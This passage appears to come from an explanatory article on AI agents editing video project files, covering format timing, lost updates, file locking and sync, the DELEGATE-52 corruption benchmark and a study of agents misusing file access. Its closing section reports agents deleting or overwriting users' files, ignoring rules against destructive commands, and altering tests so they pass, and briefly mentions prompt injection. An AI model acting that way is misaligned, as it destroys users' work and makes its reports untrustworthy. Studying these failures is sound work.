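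The formats also count time from different starting points. Hodgetts and Clarke's *Demystifying Final Cut Pro XMLs* shows one interview clip in both Final Cut Pro's XML and the older XML format that Premiere uses. In Premiere's version, the marker for the first answer is at frame 527, counted from the start of the clip. In Final Cut Pro's, the same marker's time works out to frame 108,945, because the count follows the camera's timecode, which had already passed one hour when the clip began. An agent that copied the second number into Premiere's XML would put the marker an hour too late, in a clip that lasts about nine minutes.

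For captions, an agent can avoid most of these losses by writing a subtitle file, which holds only words and times, instead of exporting the project. The project, including its masks, then stays in the app. Apple's user guide lists an import function for closed captions in Final Cut Pro, and the Premiere tool described earlier already handles captions as subtitle files.

### Markers for a lecture

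Toback's *AI Video Description To Marker Automation*, published on a Duke University site, shows how letting the AI choose the file can go wrong. Toback gave a 13-minute lecture to Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Cowork and asked both for editing advice. Both did fairly well. He then wanted the advice in Premiere as markers, labelled points on the timeline.

Gemini proposed XML, then a CSV file (a plain table), then an EDL, an old text format that lists cuts. According to Gemini, its first XML file worked but versions with more markers failed, and it should have returned to the working version instead of continuing to add fixes. Claude Cowork first insisted that Toback load a script through a menu that his copy of Premiere did not have. It then produced a CSV file that went straight into the project, and everything worked after he moved the video into that sequence. EDL files failed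 with both Gemini and Claude Cowork.

Toback asked Gemini to write a post-mortem, then rejected its conclusion. His own evidence suggests Gemini was wrong to call CSV a dead end in Premiere, since CSV worked for Claude Cowork. If an AI has only a user's report that an import failed, it is guessing at the cause, however confident its explanation sounds. The test covered only one lecture, so it is weak evidence about which product is better.

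Adobe has since begun offering a preview that lets other companies' agents work with native Premiere project files on the user's computer, according to Creative Bloq's *Adobe wants an AI agent to do your Premiere Pro editing* (2026). Sequences and bins (Premiere's folders) stay editable afterwards. If the preview works as described, an agent given Toback's request would no longer have to guess which file type Premiere will accept.

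### Catching a bad file

These failures need different tests, depending on whether the project won't open, opens but won't save, or opens with something silently missing or changed.

The simplest test for a file that won't open is to parse it, which catches a missing bracket or tag. FCPXML allows a stricter test because Apple publishes a document type definition for it, a formal list of the elements that may appear and where. Checking the file against this definition can catch a misplaced or unknown element, but not a time that falls between frames, because a document type definition can't include arithmetic rules.

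Even the app's own import checks have limits, since they can catch a missing value but accept a false one. In *FCPXML Creation issue*, a thread on Apple's developer site, a script had written times as decimals, such as 9.94s, and left out a video's format. The person who answered blamed the missing format for the error. In *FCPXML File creation using script* (2024), Final Cut Pro refused a file because an audio recording had no duration. When someone trying to help typed in a made-up duration, the file imported, with many warnings about frame boundaries.

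The agent also has to test a copy of the edited file in the user's version of the app. A Premiere project is compressed XML, and some people edit the version number inside it to open the project in an older Premiere. Emerson College's *Premiere Pro* help page says this can work between closely related versions, but across major versions the file often appears damaged or crashes on opening. Maxon's *(FCP X) Error* describes a similar problem with interchange files. Older versions of its PluralEyes program reject XML from Final Cut Pro 10.6, and one workaround is to export in an earlier version of the format.

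To catch a project that opens but won't save, someone has to open the copy, make a small change, save it, close it and open it again. This takes a minute, and Griggs's experience suggests it should be routine. An agent that can only read and write files can't run this test without the user's help, unless it is also given access to the app's interface or scripting.

An agent can find silent losses only by comparing the result with the original. Before changing anything, an agent that plans to use an interchange file can export the project, import it unchanged and see what is different, as Standke did with the volume. After the edit, it can list every clip, effect and transition and check that only the captions are new. capcut-cli has a command that compares two drafts. The comparison should use the version that the app has opened and saved, because the app may drop or change entries as it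 reads them.

An agent can find some faults by counting the clips in the timeline. *Some FCPXML timing question*, posted to an Apple mailing list, describes a generated file of 35 clips that Final Cut Pro imported without errors, though the resulting timeline could contain 40, some of them duplicates with strange timings. Counting transitions would not reveal the problem with Autodesk's dissolves, because their number stays the same. Comparing two FCPXML exports would not reveal a lost Magnetic Mask either, since the mask is missing from both. To find faults like these, the agent has to look at the picture, for example by exporting a few frames from the app before and after the edit.

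Rendering the frames outside the app is quicker, but it may miss what needs checking. Bladeworks turns FCPXML into video without Final Cut Pro and includes instructions for AI agents, but it has no font engine of its own and does not support masks made by machine learning. It can help check cuts and layout, but not how the captions look or whether the masks survived.

An app can make much of this unnecessary. Beutl's *Editing with AI Agents* describes a video editor that has agents submit their changes through its undo history and lets them render still images to check the result.

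### Who chose the file

In each of these three cases, a person chose to have the project file edited directly. Griggs asked for the captions to go into the file, and anyone who installs capcut-cli has chosen to edit drafts directly. *Editing Video with Natural Language* describes a video agent whose developers had it read and write the project's structured description because they expected this to suit a language model better than clicking through an editor.

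There seems to be no published case of an agent in a video app rewriting the project file without being asked. The Duke test comes closest, since Gemini and Claude Cowork proposed the file types themselves, but those files were for Premiere to import, and neither AI rewrote the project file. It has probably happened, though, since agents in the desktop tests often turned to shell commands. A user whose captions appeared as expected would have little reason to ask how the agent added them, let alone write about it.

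## What happens when the app has the same document open

If an agent edits a draft that CapCut has open, CapCut may overwrite the edit. The same can happen with any app that works on a copy in memory and later saves the whole project, because the agent changes only the copy on disk. If the app and the agent each save their own copy, the later save erases whatever the earlier one added, which programmers call a lost update.

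Suppose a user has a video open in an editor that saves automatically, and an agent writes captions into the project file.

| Time | Event | App's copy | File on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | User opens the project | No captions | No captions |
| 10:05 | Agent writes the captions | No captions | 200 captions |
| 10:06 | User trims a clip | Trim, no captions | 200 captions |
| 10:07 | App autosaves | Trim, no captions | Trim, no captions |

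The agent may have read the file back at 10:05, counted 200 captions and correctly reported that the job was done. Two minutes later, the app saved its own version over the file and the captions were lost. A parser would find nothing wrong, because every version of the file was valid. The failure can also look random, because it depends on whether the user has changed anything in the app. If the user hadn't trimmed the clip, the app would have had nothing to save and the captions would have survived a little longer.

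The agent can also overwrite the user's edits. At 10:00 the agent reads the project file and starts speech recognition, which takes ten minutes. At 10:04 the user cuts two seconds from the opening interview, and the app saves. At 10:10 the agent adds captions to the version it read at 10:00 and writes that version to disk. The file now has the captions but not the cut. The user still sees the cut on screen, because the app hasn't reread the file, and may notice the loss only after reopening the project days later. If the user keeps editing instead, the app's next save restores the cut and removes the captions.

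Merging the two edits doesn't fully solve this. The agent worked out its caption times from the 10:00 version, and the cut moved everything after it two seconds earlier. A file with both edits would show almost every caption two seconds late. An agent that finds a newer version of the project has to recalculate the times.

### Who owns an open document

Wang and colleagues give their agent a written rule that an app owns any document it has open, meaning that the next save will write the app's copy to disk. The agent should therefore make the change in the app and save it there. If it can't change the property through the app, it should save and close the document, edit the file with a library that supports the format, parse the result and reopen the document.

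For captions, saving first puts the user's latest cut into the file. Closing the project removes the copy in memory, so the app can't write it back later. Parsing catches some kinds of damage before the app loads the file, and reopening gives the user a view that matches the disk. The rule also lets the agent confirm that there are no unsaved changes, but this is safe only if the document then closes, because an open project may have new changes a minute later.

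It can be hard to tell whether a project is closed. Adobe warns in a Premiere tutorial that closing the Project panel doesn't close the project file, and that users need the Close Project command for that. Wang and colleagues' tools can return an incomplete window list when an app doesn't respond, and their instructions tell the agent not to assume that a missing window has closed. An agent that can't tell whether a project is closed should treat it as open.

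Scripting the app mostly avoids conflicts with the open document, because it edits the live project. Closing the project interrupts the user and may clear the undo history, so an agent that has to edit the file directly should do the slow work first. For example, an agent adding captions can transcribe the footage while the user edits, then ask the user to close the project, read the latest version and write the captions in a few seconds.

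However, the rule is only text that the model reads. The accompanying tools block a click if the windows have moved since the last screenshot, but those checks cover only desktop input, so a shell command can still overwrite an open project. Such guidance does seem to help, since a longer set of instructions in the same package cut the share of malformed desktop calls from 17.37% to 1.36%. But that figure doesn't measure how often an agent overwrites an open document.

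Changes to an app's settings can be lost in the same way. Many apps read their settings when they start and keep them in memory. If an agent changes the default caption font in the settings file while the app is running, the app may write the old font back when the user quits, and may also undo any other change the agent made to that file. Wang and colleagues tell the agent to use the app's settings window, and to edit the file only if the app is closed or rereads it. The agent should then check that the app is using the new setting, for example by creating a caption and looking at its font.

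### What locks and safe saves prevent

macOS generally doesn't stop two programs from writing to the same file. Apple's *Exclusive File Access in Mac OS X* (2002) explains that the system's Unix layer allows this by default. It offers "advisory" locks, which work only between programs that check for them. The designers avoided compulsory locks because a program could use one to block another program from a file it needed. Apple now marks the note as legacy, but its point about advisory locks still matters for agents, since a script that doesn't check for a lock can write anyway. An advisory lock also disappears when the program closes the file, so an app that reads a project into memory and then closes the file holds no such lock, even while the project's window is open.

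The same note describes a common workaround called a lockfile. Before opening "foo", an app tries to create a file called "foo.lock" beside it. If that file already exists, the app assumes another program is using "foo". There is no agreed standard for naming these files, so each app has its own convention.

Premiere's project locking seems to work this way. *FAQ* (Rameez_Khan, 2017), a post on Adobe's forum, explains that locking warns editors when someone else has a project open for writing and lets them open it as read-only. According to Adobe, locking is an option in the Collaboration preferences, where each editor enters a user name. Without it, people can easily cause lost updates themselves. *Premiere Pro CC 2019 NOT locking projects* (editbay3_vertigopost, 2019) describes two editors who kept saving over each other's work and had to rebuild what was lost. The accepted answer was that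 someone hadn't enabled locking.

In *Oening a Production causes all future projects to lock by default* (2024), a user at an agency reports that Premiere locked editors out of their own projects. The agency got around this by deleting the lock file. This suggests that Premiere checks for the lock file, but that the file would not stop a script from writing to the project. An agent can still check for the file before it writes. If the file is there, someone may well have the project open, but the project could also be open without one, because locking may be switched off.

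Safe saving, also called atomic replacement, prevents half-written projects but not lost updates. The app moves a finished file into the place of the old one, so another program should see either the whole old version or the whole new one. The details depend on the file system, as Elliott, a support engineer at Apple, notes in the forum thread *How to prevent holes from being created by cluster_write() in files*. An update can still be lost because the new version may be complete but out of date. In the second example above, an agent that saved safely would still erase the user's cut.

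An app that detects a changed modification date can also warn the user before it saves. Apple's documentation, as Randall Meadows quoted it on a developer mailing list in 2008, describes an alert that informs the user that another application has changed the file and lets them choose whether to save anyway. In the first example, the alert could stop the app from silently removing the captions. But the user still has to choose between the trim and the captions, perhaps without knowing that the "other application" was an agent. The Mac may keep the rejected version as an earlier revision, but someone has to combine the two versions.

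An agent can use a similar check to protect the user's edits. It records a fingerprint of the file's contents when it reads the project, then checks the file against that fingerprint just before writing. If the file has changed, the agent starts again from the newer version. The app could still save the file between the check and the write, but that gap is a fraction of a second instead of ten minutes.

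### File coordination

Apple has a more complete mechanism called file coordination, which combines a lock with notices to other programs. *Taking Advantage of File Coordination* (Piccirelli, 2011), a talk by an Apple engineer, gives the example of dragging an open TextEdit document into Mail. Mail's request to read the file prompts TextEdit to save first, so the attachment contains the latest text. While one program is writing, others that use the mechanism wait for it to finish.

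The option to write "for merging" fits the caption problem closely. It first gives the app a chance to save the user's changes, then gives the requesting program exclusive access to the file while it reads the new version and writes its own. An agent using this option would see the user's cut, place the captions correctly and save them, and the app would receive a notice to reload. Piccirelli stresses that other programs are waiting in the meantime, so the agent should have its transcript ready before it asks to write.

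Agents that edit files with an ordinary shell command or Python script don't get this protection, because those tools don't use file coordination. Apple's accounts differ on whether the app receives a notice of such edits. Piccirelli said that TextEdit would receive one if someone edited its open document with Emacs, a text editor that didn't use file coordination. But *NSFilePresenter*, Apple's current reference page, states that apps receive no notice of changes made with low-level writes. It is safer for an agent to assume that the app won't receive a notice.

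A notice helps only if the app is built to receive it and can reload the document. Apple's *NSFileCoordinator* says that parts of an app must register to receive notices. Reloading can also be difficult. In a 2012 exchange with Martin Hewitson on an Apple mailing list, another developer advised closing and reopening any document built on Core Data, Apple's framework for storing linked objects. Apple's *Creating an Outstanding User Experience* also warns that a file can move or disappear after a program finds it but before coordination begins. Closing and reopening the project is more dependable unless the app's maker documents that the app reloads changed projects.

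### When a third program is watching

Other programs may be monitoring the files an agent edits. Shopify has a command-line tool for developers who work on themes, the files that control how an online shop looks. Shopify's *Online Store 2.0* describes an option that copies changes from Shopify's web-based theme editor back to the developer's computer. If an agent edits the same theme on that computer, the tool has to handle changes from both the editor and the agent.

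*--theme-editor-sync deletes JSON files when modified externally (e.g., by AI coding tools)* is a single bug report from a user of Shopify CLI 3.88.1. The user reported that when Claude Code edited a JSON file in the theme, the tool sometimes deleted the file instead of uploading the change. The user couldn't reproduce the fault while trying to record it. The thread had nine replies and 48 views when it appeared in a Shopify forum list in January 2026.

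A few other developers recognised the problem, though, and one avoided the option altogether. Another recovered deleted files by saving them again from a code editor where they were still open. A third sometimes lost the file because they had already closed its tab. In these cases an open copy could restore the work, whereas in the earlier examples the app's outdated copy caused the loss.

Someone in the thread later reproduced the deletions but didn't mention an agent. They ran a command to download the theme, forgetting that the synchronising tool was running in another window, and lost several JSON files that still existed on Shopify's servers. A Shopify employee replied that these were two separate problems and promised to work on both. Shopify's release notes for version 3.90.0 list a fix to stop the option deleting files in a race condition, where the result depends on which of two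 operations happens first. The notes don't mention the thread, but the option and the symptom match. It is less clear whether the fix also covers the download command.

Shopify hasn't explained the fault in detail in the thread or the notes, but a synchronising program could plausibly make this kind of mistake. When a file exists on only one side, the program has to determine whether that side created it or the other side deleted it. If the program checks after an agent deletes a file but before the agent writes the replacement, it may treat the deletion as permanent.

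A 2026 Cursor bug report, *Delete & re-creation of file cause duplicated data*, describes a similar problem. A reply suggests that the editor keeps a file's old contents in memory while the file is deleted and recreated on disk. An agent can reduce this risk by replacing the file in one step, without deleting it first.

### How a bad write reaches other devices

Cloud storage adds another program that monitors the files. In Piccirelli's description of iCloud, the service detects when a file changes on disk, sends the new version to the user's other devices, and writes it to disk there for apps to read. It monitors the file system directly, so it can also detect changes made by a program that doesn't use file coordination. It presumably doesn't check whether ScreenFlow can still save the project, so a damaged file could reach the user's laptop before anyone has opened it on the desktop.

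A project made of several files is at greater risk. File coordination treats a bundle as one unit, so iCloud waits until a coordinated program has finished writing to it. If an agent changes the files one by one without coordination, iCloud could upload the bundle with only some of the changes.

If two devices have changed the same document, iCloud chooses one version to leave in the file and keeps the other as a "conflict version". The user's work still exists, but the agent's version may be the one that opens. This is Piccirelli's description of iCloud as it was in 2011, and other services have their own rules. According to the thread with Elliott's comments, two computers can't safely work on projects on a shared network drive unless something coordinates them.

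Deletions can also spread. In *Remote-SSH physically deletes recently-edited tracked files when a second client connects*, a Cursor user reports that recently edited files vanished from a remote computer when a second device connected to it. The user blames an outdated or empty record of which files should exist. This is one person's diagnosis, but any syncing system that relied on such a record could cause similar damage.

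An agent can avoid many of these problems by working on a copy outside the synchronised folder. Once someone has opened and saved the copy in the app, and the original project is closed on every device, the agent can move the copy into place. The user should also keep the earlier version somewhere that doesn't synchronise, because syncing may overwrite the version on a second laptop within seconds.

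## How accurately language models rewrite documents

An agent can close the project and pause syncing but still damage a file by copying it incorrectly. If it corrects one misspelt caption by rewriting the whole subtitle file, the model also has to reproduce all the other words and timestamps, and it may get any of them wrong.

DELEGATE-52 measures how often this kind of damage happens. It simulates a user who gives a model a long series of edits to one document and doesn't check the results in between. Laban, Schnabel and Neville, researchers at Microsoft, published it in April 2026. They tested 19 models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

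### One round trip

The benchmark has 310 "work environments" in 52 domains, including accounting ledgers, recipes, sheet music, crystal structures and Python code. Each environment contains a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) and usually five to ten editing tasks. It also contains distractors, which are files on a related subject that the model doesn't need.

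Each task is a pair of instructions, and the second reverses the first. In an example from IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*, the model splits a nonprofit's ledger into separate files by expense category, then merges them back into one. If it does both perfectly, the merged ledger matches the original. If it drops an entry or mistypes an amount during the split, the error should still be there after the merge.

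In symbols, let *s* be the original document and *M* the model. The model follows the forward instruction *x*→ to produce *t* = *M*(*s*; *x*→), then the backward instruction *x*← to produce *ŝ* = *M*(*t*; *x*←). The researchers chain ten such round trips with varying tasks, each starting from the document that the last one produced. The reconstruction score after *k* interactions, or *k*/2 round trips, is

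RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*ₖ⸝₂)

where *ŝ*ₖ⸝₂ is the document after the last round trip and "sim" measures how closely it matches the original, from 0 to 1.

Each domain has its own program for calculating "sim". For a ledger, the program reads the entries and compares their contents, so a harmless change in spacing doesn't lower the score. The researchers tested these programs by deleting parts of documents. If *K* of *N* parts were missing, the score could be no higher than 1 − *K*/*N*, so a ledger missing 10 of its 100 entries can score at most 90%.

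This method doesn't need a correct version of the split ledger, which would be expensive to prepare for thousands of tasks. But it can't show which of the two edits caused an error, and a model that ignored both instructions would get a perfect score. To check whether models were ignoring instructions, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. It classified 93.8% of them as full or partial attempts. About one step in six was only a partial attempt, which is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

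### Twenty interactions

The three best models finished with these results:

| Model | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with a critical failure in the first round trip | Runs with one by the tenth | Share of loss from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9% | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1% | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 13.9% | 55.2% | 80.9% |

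A critical failure is a round trip in which the score falls by at least ten points.

Most of Gemini's loss came from critical failures, which occurred in 38.1% of runs. Averaged over every run, the loss from these failures was 19.2 points, so the affected runs lost about 50 points each. Smaller losses averaged only about three points per run. If the total loss had been spread evenly, it would have been 1 − 0.809^(1/20), or about 1.1% per interaction, which a user might have caught by looking over the document every few edits.

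Judging by the table, about one in 20 round trips produces a first critical failure, so a user who tries Gemini on one document and finds no mistakes hasn't learned much about its reliability. Stronger models are no better than weaker ones at avoiding small errors, according to the researchers, but they have fewer critical failures, and these come later.

News reports have described some of these results imprecisely. IT Brew wrote that the top models corrupted data about one-quarter of the time, but the 25% is the average share of content that no longer matched the original, which does not directly measure how often an edit goes wrong. IBM's *LLMs corrupt the documents they work on* gives a loss of 18% after one round trip and over 50% after ten. Those figures are averages over all 19 models, including GPT-4o, which finished with a score of 14.7%. Danjou, in *The Hidden Corruption Tax of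 AI Delegation*, more carefully treats the 25% as a proxy for cumulative drift, not a prediction about the next edit.

The type of damage also changes as models improve. The researchers counted the entries in each document before and after a round trip. Missing entries explained 70–73% of the loss for the weakest models but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rest of the loss for those two models came from entries that were present but wrong, which a simple count can miss. One expert quoted by IT Brew recommends word-count checks on documents that shouldn't change, which would catch a missing paragraph but probably not a wrong date. Similarly, counting the captions in a subtitle file wouldn't show that the model had changed their times.

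There seem to be no published DELEGATE-52 results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Opus 5.5, and no independent replication. The published scores are for models that their makers have since replaced. Newer models probably do better, since OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. It is hard to guess how much better, so the 25% figure is not a reliable estimate of the current error rate.

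### Size, distractors and type of document

The researchers tested document size separately, using GPT-5.4 on documents from five domains. They cut each document down to several lengths and asked the model to make the same edits at each length, without distractors.

| Document size | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 2,000 tokens | 98.4% | 89.9% |
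| 4,000 tokens | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 6,000 tokens | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 8,000 tokens | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

The 6,000-token documents had the best score after one round trip but had lost more than a quarter of their content after ten, so a short trial can be badly misleading. The figures are rough because they cover only five domains and one model, but the long-run scores fall at every step.

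Distractors also did more harm as the number of interactions grew. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions, but by 6.3 points after 20, from 71.5% to 77.8%. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60%, though the model lost content more slowly in the second half.

In a separate test, GPT-5.4 scored 66.9% after 20 interactions when the tasks varied, and 87.1% when it repeated the same pair of instructions ten times. Someone who makes the same kind of correction every week may therefore see less damage than someone who asks for a new rearrangement each time.

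Models copied structured, repetitive documents best and ordinary prose worst. Python files lost less than 1% on average. After a single round trip, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3% in science and engineering, 94.4% in creative work and media, and 89.9% on everyday documents such as recipes. A subtitle file mixes the two, with numbers and times in a strict pattern and text that is ordinary speech. Models may preserve the times more reliably than the text, but a wrong time is harder to notice when reading.

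Models did worse at splitting and merging files than at changing short pieces of text. Average scores fell from 94.0% for tasks with one kind of operation to 82.6% for tasks that combined five. Scores were only weakly linked to any one operation, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

Models did much worse on images than on text. In a small test on six photographs, nine image models made reversible edits such as changing summer leaves to autumn colours. The best models scored about 28–30% after 20 interactions. The score is based on structure, colours and individual pixels, so an image that a person would accept may still score low. Even so, the results suggest that an agent shouldn't regenerate a video's title card just to change one word on it.

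### Why tools did not help

These scores come from models that received the documents as text and wrote out the new versions. Agents also have tools, which should help, so the researchers tested four models with five tools for reading, writing and deleting files, running Python scripts, and signalling that they had finished.

All four models scored lower, with GPT-5.4 falling from 71.5% to 68.3%, GPT-5.2 from 66.1% to 63.4%, GPT-5.1 from 60.5% to 52.1% and GPT-4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%. They did worse even though the setup gave the agents an advantage with distractors, since they saw only the file names at first and could leave the files unopened.

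IBM attributes the drop to the amount of text an agent has to handle. GPT-5.4 took in about twice as many tokens with tools as without them, and Mihai Criveti, an IBM engineer, says many models start to struggle at around 10,000 tokens. The size test partly supports him, but length can't be the only cause, since GPT-5.4 still lost 8.6% of documents that were only 1,000 tokens long. Criveti also says that a well-designed agent improves results and a badly designed one makes them worse. That is plausible, though he is chief architect of an IBM product for building agents.

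Microsoft responded to the discussion in May 2026 with *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which calls the benchmark a stress test and says its simple set of tools should not be taken as representative of production systems. According to the note, production systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks, better coordination and tools for specific document types.

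The objection is fair for the tools experiment. The only dedicated tool for changing a file replaced all of its contents, so changing one line meant writing a script or reproducing the whole document. GPT-5.4 used each method in about half of its runs. The harness accepted the work once the agent had written something and called the finishing tool, without comparing the result with the original. Agents might well have scored higher if the harness had included a tool for replacing one passage or had shown them a list of everything they had changed.

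But Microsoft gives no scores for a production system on the same tasks, so the size of any improvement is unknown. The objection also doesn't apply to the results without tools, and the note repeats that strong models lost roughly 19–34% over 20 interactions. Many people run agents on their own files with little more than file tools and a shell, which is similar to what the researchers tested. The experiment is good evidence that a shell alone doesn't make an agent edit accurately, but it can't support strong conclusions about agents built for one file format.

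### Whole files and targeted edits

When a model rewrites a whole file, it can make a mistake on any token. If it copied each token correctly 99.99% of the time, its chance of copying a 5,000-token file perfectly would be 0.9999^5000, or about 61%. Its chance of writing a 50-token replacement correctly would be 99.5%. These aren't realistic error rates, because real errors come in clusters, as the critical failures show, but writing fewer tokens still gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

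In a targeted edit, the agent specifies a passage and its replacement, and ordinary code makes the change. The rest of the file stays identical because the model never writes it. Danjou points out that people tend to want an agent to rewrite the whole document instead of fixing one line, and that whole-document rewrites do the most damage.

*PatchWrite* (2026) applies the targeted method to research papers that an AI has drafted. The model may change only a limited passage. The system keeps the change only if the paper still compiles (turns into a finished document without errors) and its numbers pass a check against the evidence. Logs from the product that includes PatchWrite already showed broken formatting and unsupported numbers in real jobs. The live test used one model on a small set of short articles, so it is only weak evidence of how often the method works on long ones.

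Another reason to avoid rewriting is that the model has to output the whole document for every edit, which *LEDGER* (2026) puts at 5,000 to 100,000 tokens for the documents it considers. LEDGER instead follows the links between sections to find those that an edit affects. Its comparison with full regeneration is a calculation, so it supports the claim about token use but doesn't show that rewriting is less accurate.

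Targeted edits have their own risks, some of them worse than those of rewriting the whole file. Replacing "Jon" with "John" throughout a subtitle file also turns "Jones" into "Johnes". A script that uses the wrong frame rate can misplace all 200 captions, whereas a model retyping the file might get only three wrong. But the script's mistake follows a pattern, so it is easier to notice and to correct with a second script than three unrelated mistakes, which could stay in the video until a viewer finds them.

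A small edit can also make content elsewhere out of date. For example, cutting footage from a video makes the times of later captions wrong. LEDGER's links are meant to solve this problem in documents. In a video project, the agent has to identify which captions, effects and audio clips depend on the part it changed.

A script that changes one caption may look like a targeted edit, but if it saves the whole project again through a library, the library can damage the rest. Using a more careful model won't remove that risk.

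### What applies to project files

All the text documents in DELEGATE-52 were plain text that a model could read directly. The nearest equivalents in video editing are subtitle files, FCPXML and CapCut's older drafts. A subtitle file with 200 captions would be about 8,000 tokens, at roughly 40 tokens per caption. In the size test, GPT-5.4 kept only 67.4% of documents of that length after 20 interactions. An agent that has to correct such a file repeatedly should replace individual captions instead of rewriting the whole file.

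DELEGATE-52 scores are a much weaker guide to how well an agent will edit a bundle like ScreenFlow's, which a model is unlikely to write out token by token. They don't measure how well an agent works out such a format, which was the hard part for Griggs's agent, or how likely a script is to follow the app's rules.

The benchmark also excludes tasks like the original caption request, which only add material, because a model could reverse them by deleting what it had added. Adding captions to a finished project should disturb the existing content less than the tested edits do, provided the agent doesn't rewrite the project to add them. The results are more relevant to a request such as "move all the interviews to the start and regroup them by topic".

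Tests on real office files come closer to the problem of project files. *WordEval* (2026) tests how eight agent systems edit Word documents, including whether they preserve what was already there. Many of the systems struggled even with single operations, and the strongest scored lower when combining several. The documents were artificial and the instructions precise, so the scores don't predict how well an agent would handle an ordinary contract. They do show that agents need more than skill with text to edit files with a complicated structure.

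Language models also have difficulty checking the result. In the DELEGATE-52 study, GPT-5.4's ratings of how well two versions of a document matched had a correlation of 0.63 with those of the specialised programs. On harder cases, where the two versions were of similar length, this fell to 0.47. Models tended to rate the match too highly, because a damaged document can still look much like the original. An agent that rereads a subtitle file it has edited and reports it unchanged may be making the same mistake, so it should use a program to compare the captions and times instead.

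Such a program can also be too strict. *DocOps* (2026), another benchmark for document editing, checks the requested edit, the file's structure and the content that should have stayed the same. An expert who reviewed 128 of its decisions found one case where an agent had correctly removed a blank page but failed the check, because the checker required the page break to be stored in a particular way. A video project can also store the same edit in more than one form, so someone has to decide which differences matter before a program can check for them.

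## Changes the user did not ask for

An agent that copies a project perfectly can still make changes that nobody wanted. While adding captions, it might shorten a pause in an interview or delete old exports to free disk space. A change is unrequested if the user didn't ask for it and the task didn't need it. The second condition matters because most tasks require changes the user doesn't mention. New captions may need their own track in the timeline, for example, and a user who asks for captions has in effect asked for that track too.

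Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of agents misusing their access to files, in what they call the first systematic study of the problem. Most of the reports concern code, though some involve documents, photos or audio. Similar mistakes could happen in a video project.

### Four causes

Sometimes the agent pursues the wrong goal. One user asked Claude Code to reorganise a folder and expected it to archive any files that didn't fit a category. It deleted them instead, and the user lost years of teaching resources. Programmers see a less obvious version when they ask an agent to fix a failing test and it changes what the test expects, so the test passes but the program is still broken. Similarly, an agent whose captions keep failing a check for overlaps could pass the check by deleting every second caption.

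In other cases the agent takes the requested action but applies it too widely. A user asked GitHub's Copilot to delete the files it had created, and it deleted all the code in the project.

The agent may also have the right goal and scope but misuse a tool. On Mac and Linux computers, a tilde (~) in a command normally stands for the user's home folder, which holds nearly all of their personal files. Claude Code once tried to delete a file named with a single tilde, but it didn't mark the tilde as a file name, so the command deleted the home folder.

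The fourth cause is that the agent doesn't follow an instruction. Git, the version-control system most programmers use, can set unfinished changes aside in a "stash". One user's rules for Claude Code prohibited the command that deletes a stash, but the agent ran it anyway and destroyed three days of work. An agent in the study explained a similar lapse by saying that it concentrates on the problem and skips checking the rules. That explanation may not describe what happened inside the model, because the model generated it as it would any other text.

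A model can also lose an instruction during a long session. It can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness eventually replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the model no longer receives it. After one compaction, Claude Code violated a user's restrictions on Git, copied changes from the wrong branches (parallel versions of the project) and rewrote the project's history. Zhong and colleagues count such cases separately from ignored instructions, because even a better model can't follow a rule that is missing from its input.

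The table gives their counts, with invented examples of how each problem could appear in a video project.

| Cause | Reports | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | The agent deletes overlapping captions instead of retiming them |
| Too wide a scope | 50 | Asked to change one caption's font, it restyles every title |
| Misused tool | 27 | A badly written path deletes the footage folder, not a temporary file |
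| Instruction ignored | 38 | Told to leave the music alone, it lowers the volume under speech |
| Instruction lost | 28 | It does the same three hours later, after a compaction |

Some reports have several causes, so the counts overlap. Another 21 reports involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a project file.

Different causes need different remedies. Asking the agent to describe its plan could reveal a wrong goal, but it wouldn't have prevented the loss of the home folder, because the plan to delete one oddly named file was fine. Repeating a rule helps if the rule is no longer in the session, but may do nothing if the agent is ignoring it.

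### What the reports contain

The study covers 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issue pages, where users report faults to developers, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Zhong and colleagues excluded cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (attacks that someone had shown to work) and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits.

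The researchers labelled the first 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined their definitions. This method is sensible for so many reports, but deciding whether a report describes a wrong goal or too wide a scope is often a matter of judgement, so small differences between the counts don't mean much.

Overwriting made up 44% of the impact cases and deletion 39%. In the other 17%, an agent leaked a password or key. Leaks don't change files, and excluding them, overwriting accounted for about 53% of cases. Overwriting can also be harder to spot than deletion, because the file is still there under the same name. One user asked Codex to read a folder and found that it had replaced a research document with summaries.

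An agent can also delete files after an earlier step only seemed to work. iCloud may leave an empty placeholder on the disk for a file whose contents are stored online. Claude Cowork copied such placeholders and then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. Checking that every file name appeared in the new folder would not have revealed the problem. A video editor who keeps footage in cloud storage could lose it in the same way.

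In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on. System files accounted for 15%, the user's other files for 14% and secrets for 13%. A video project depends on footage, music and fonts that may be stored anywhere on the disk, so an agent often has a good reason to look outside the project folder.

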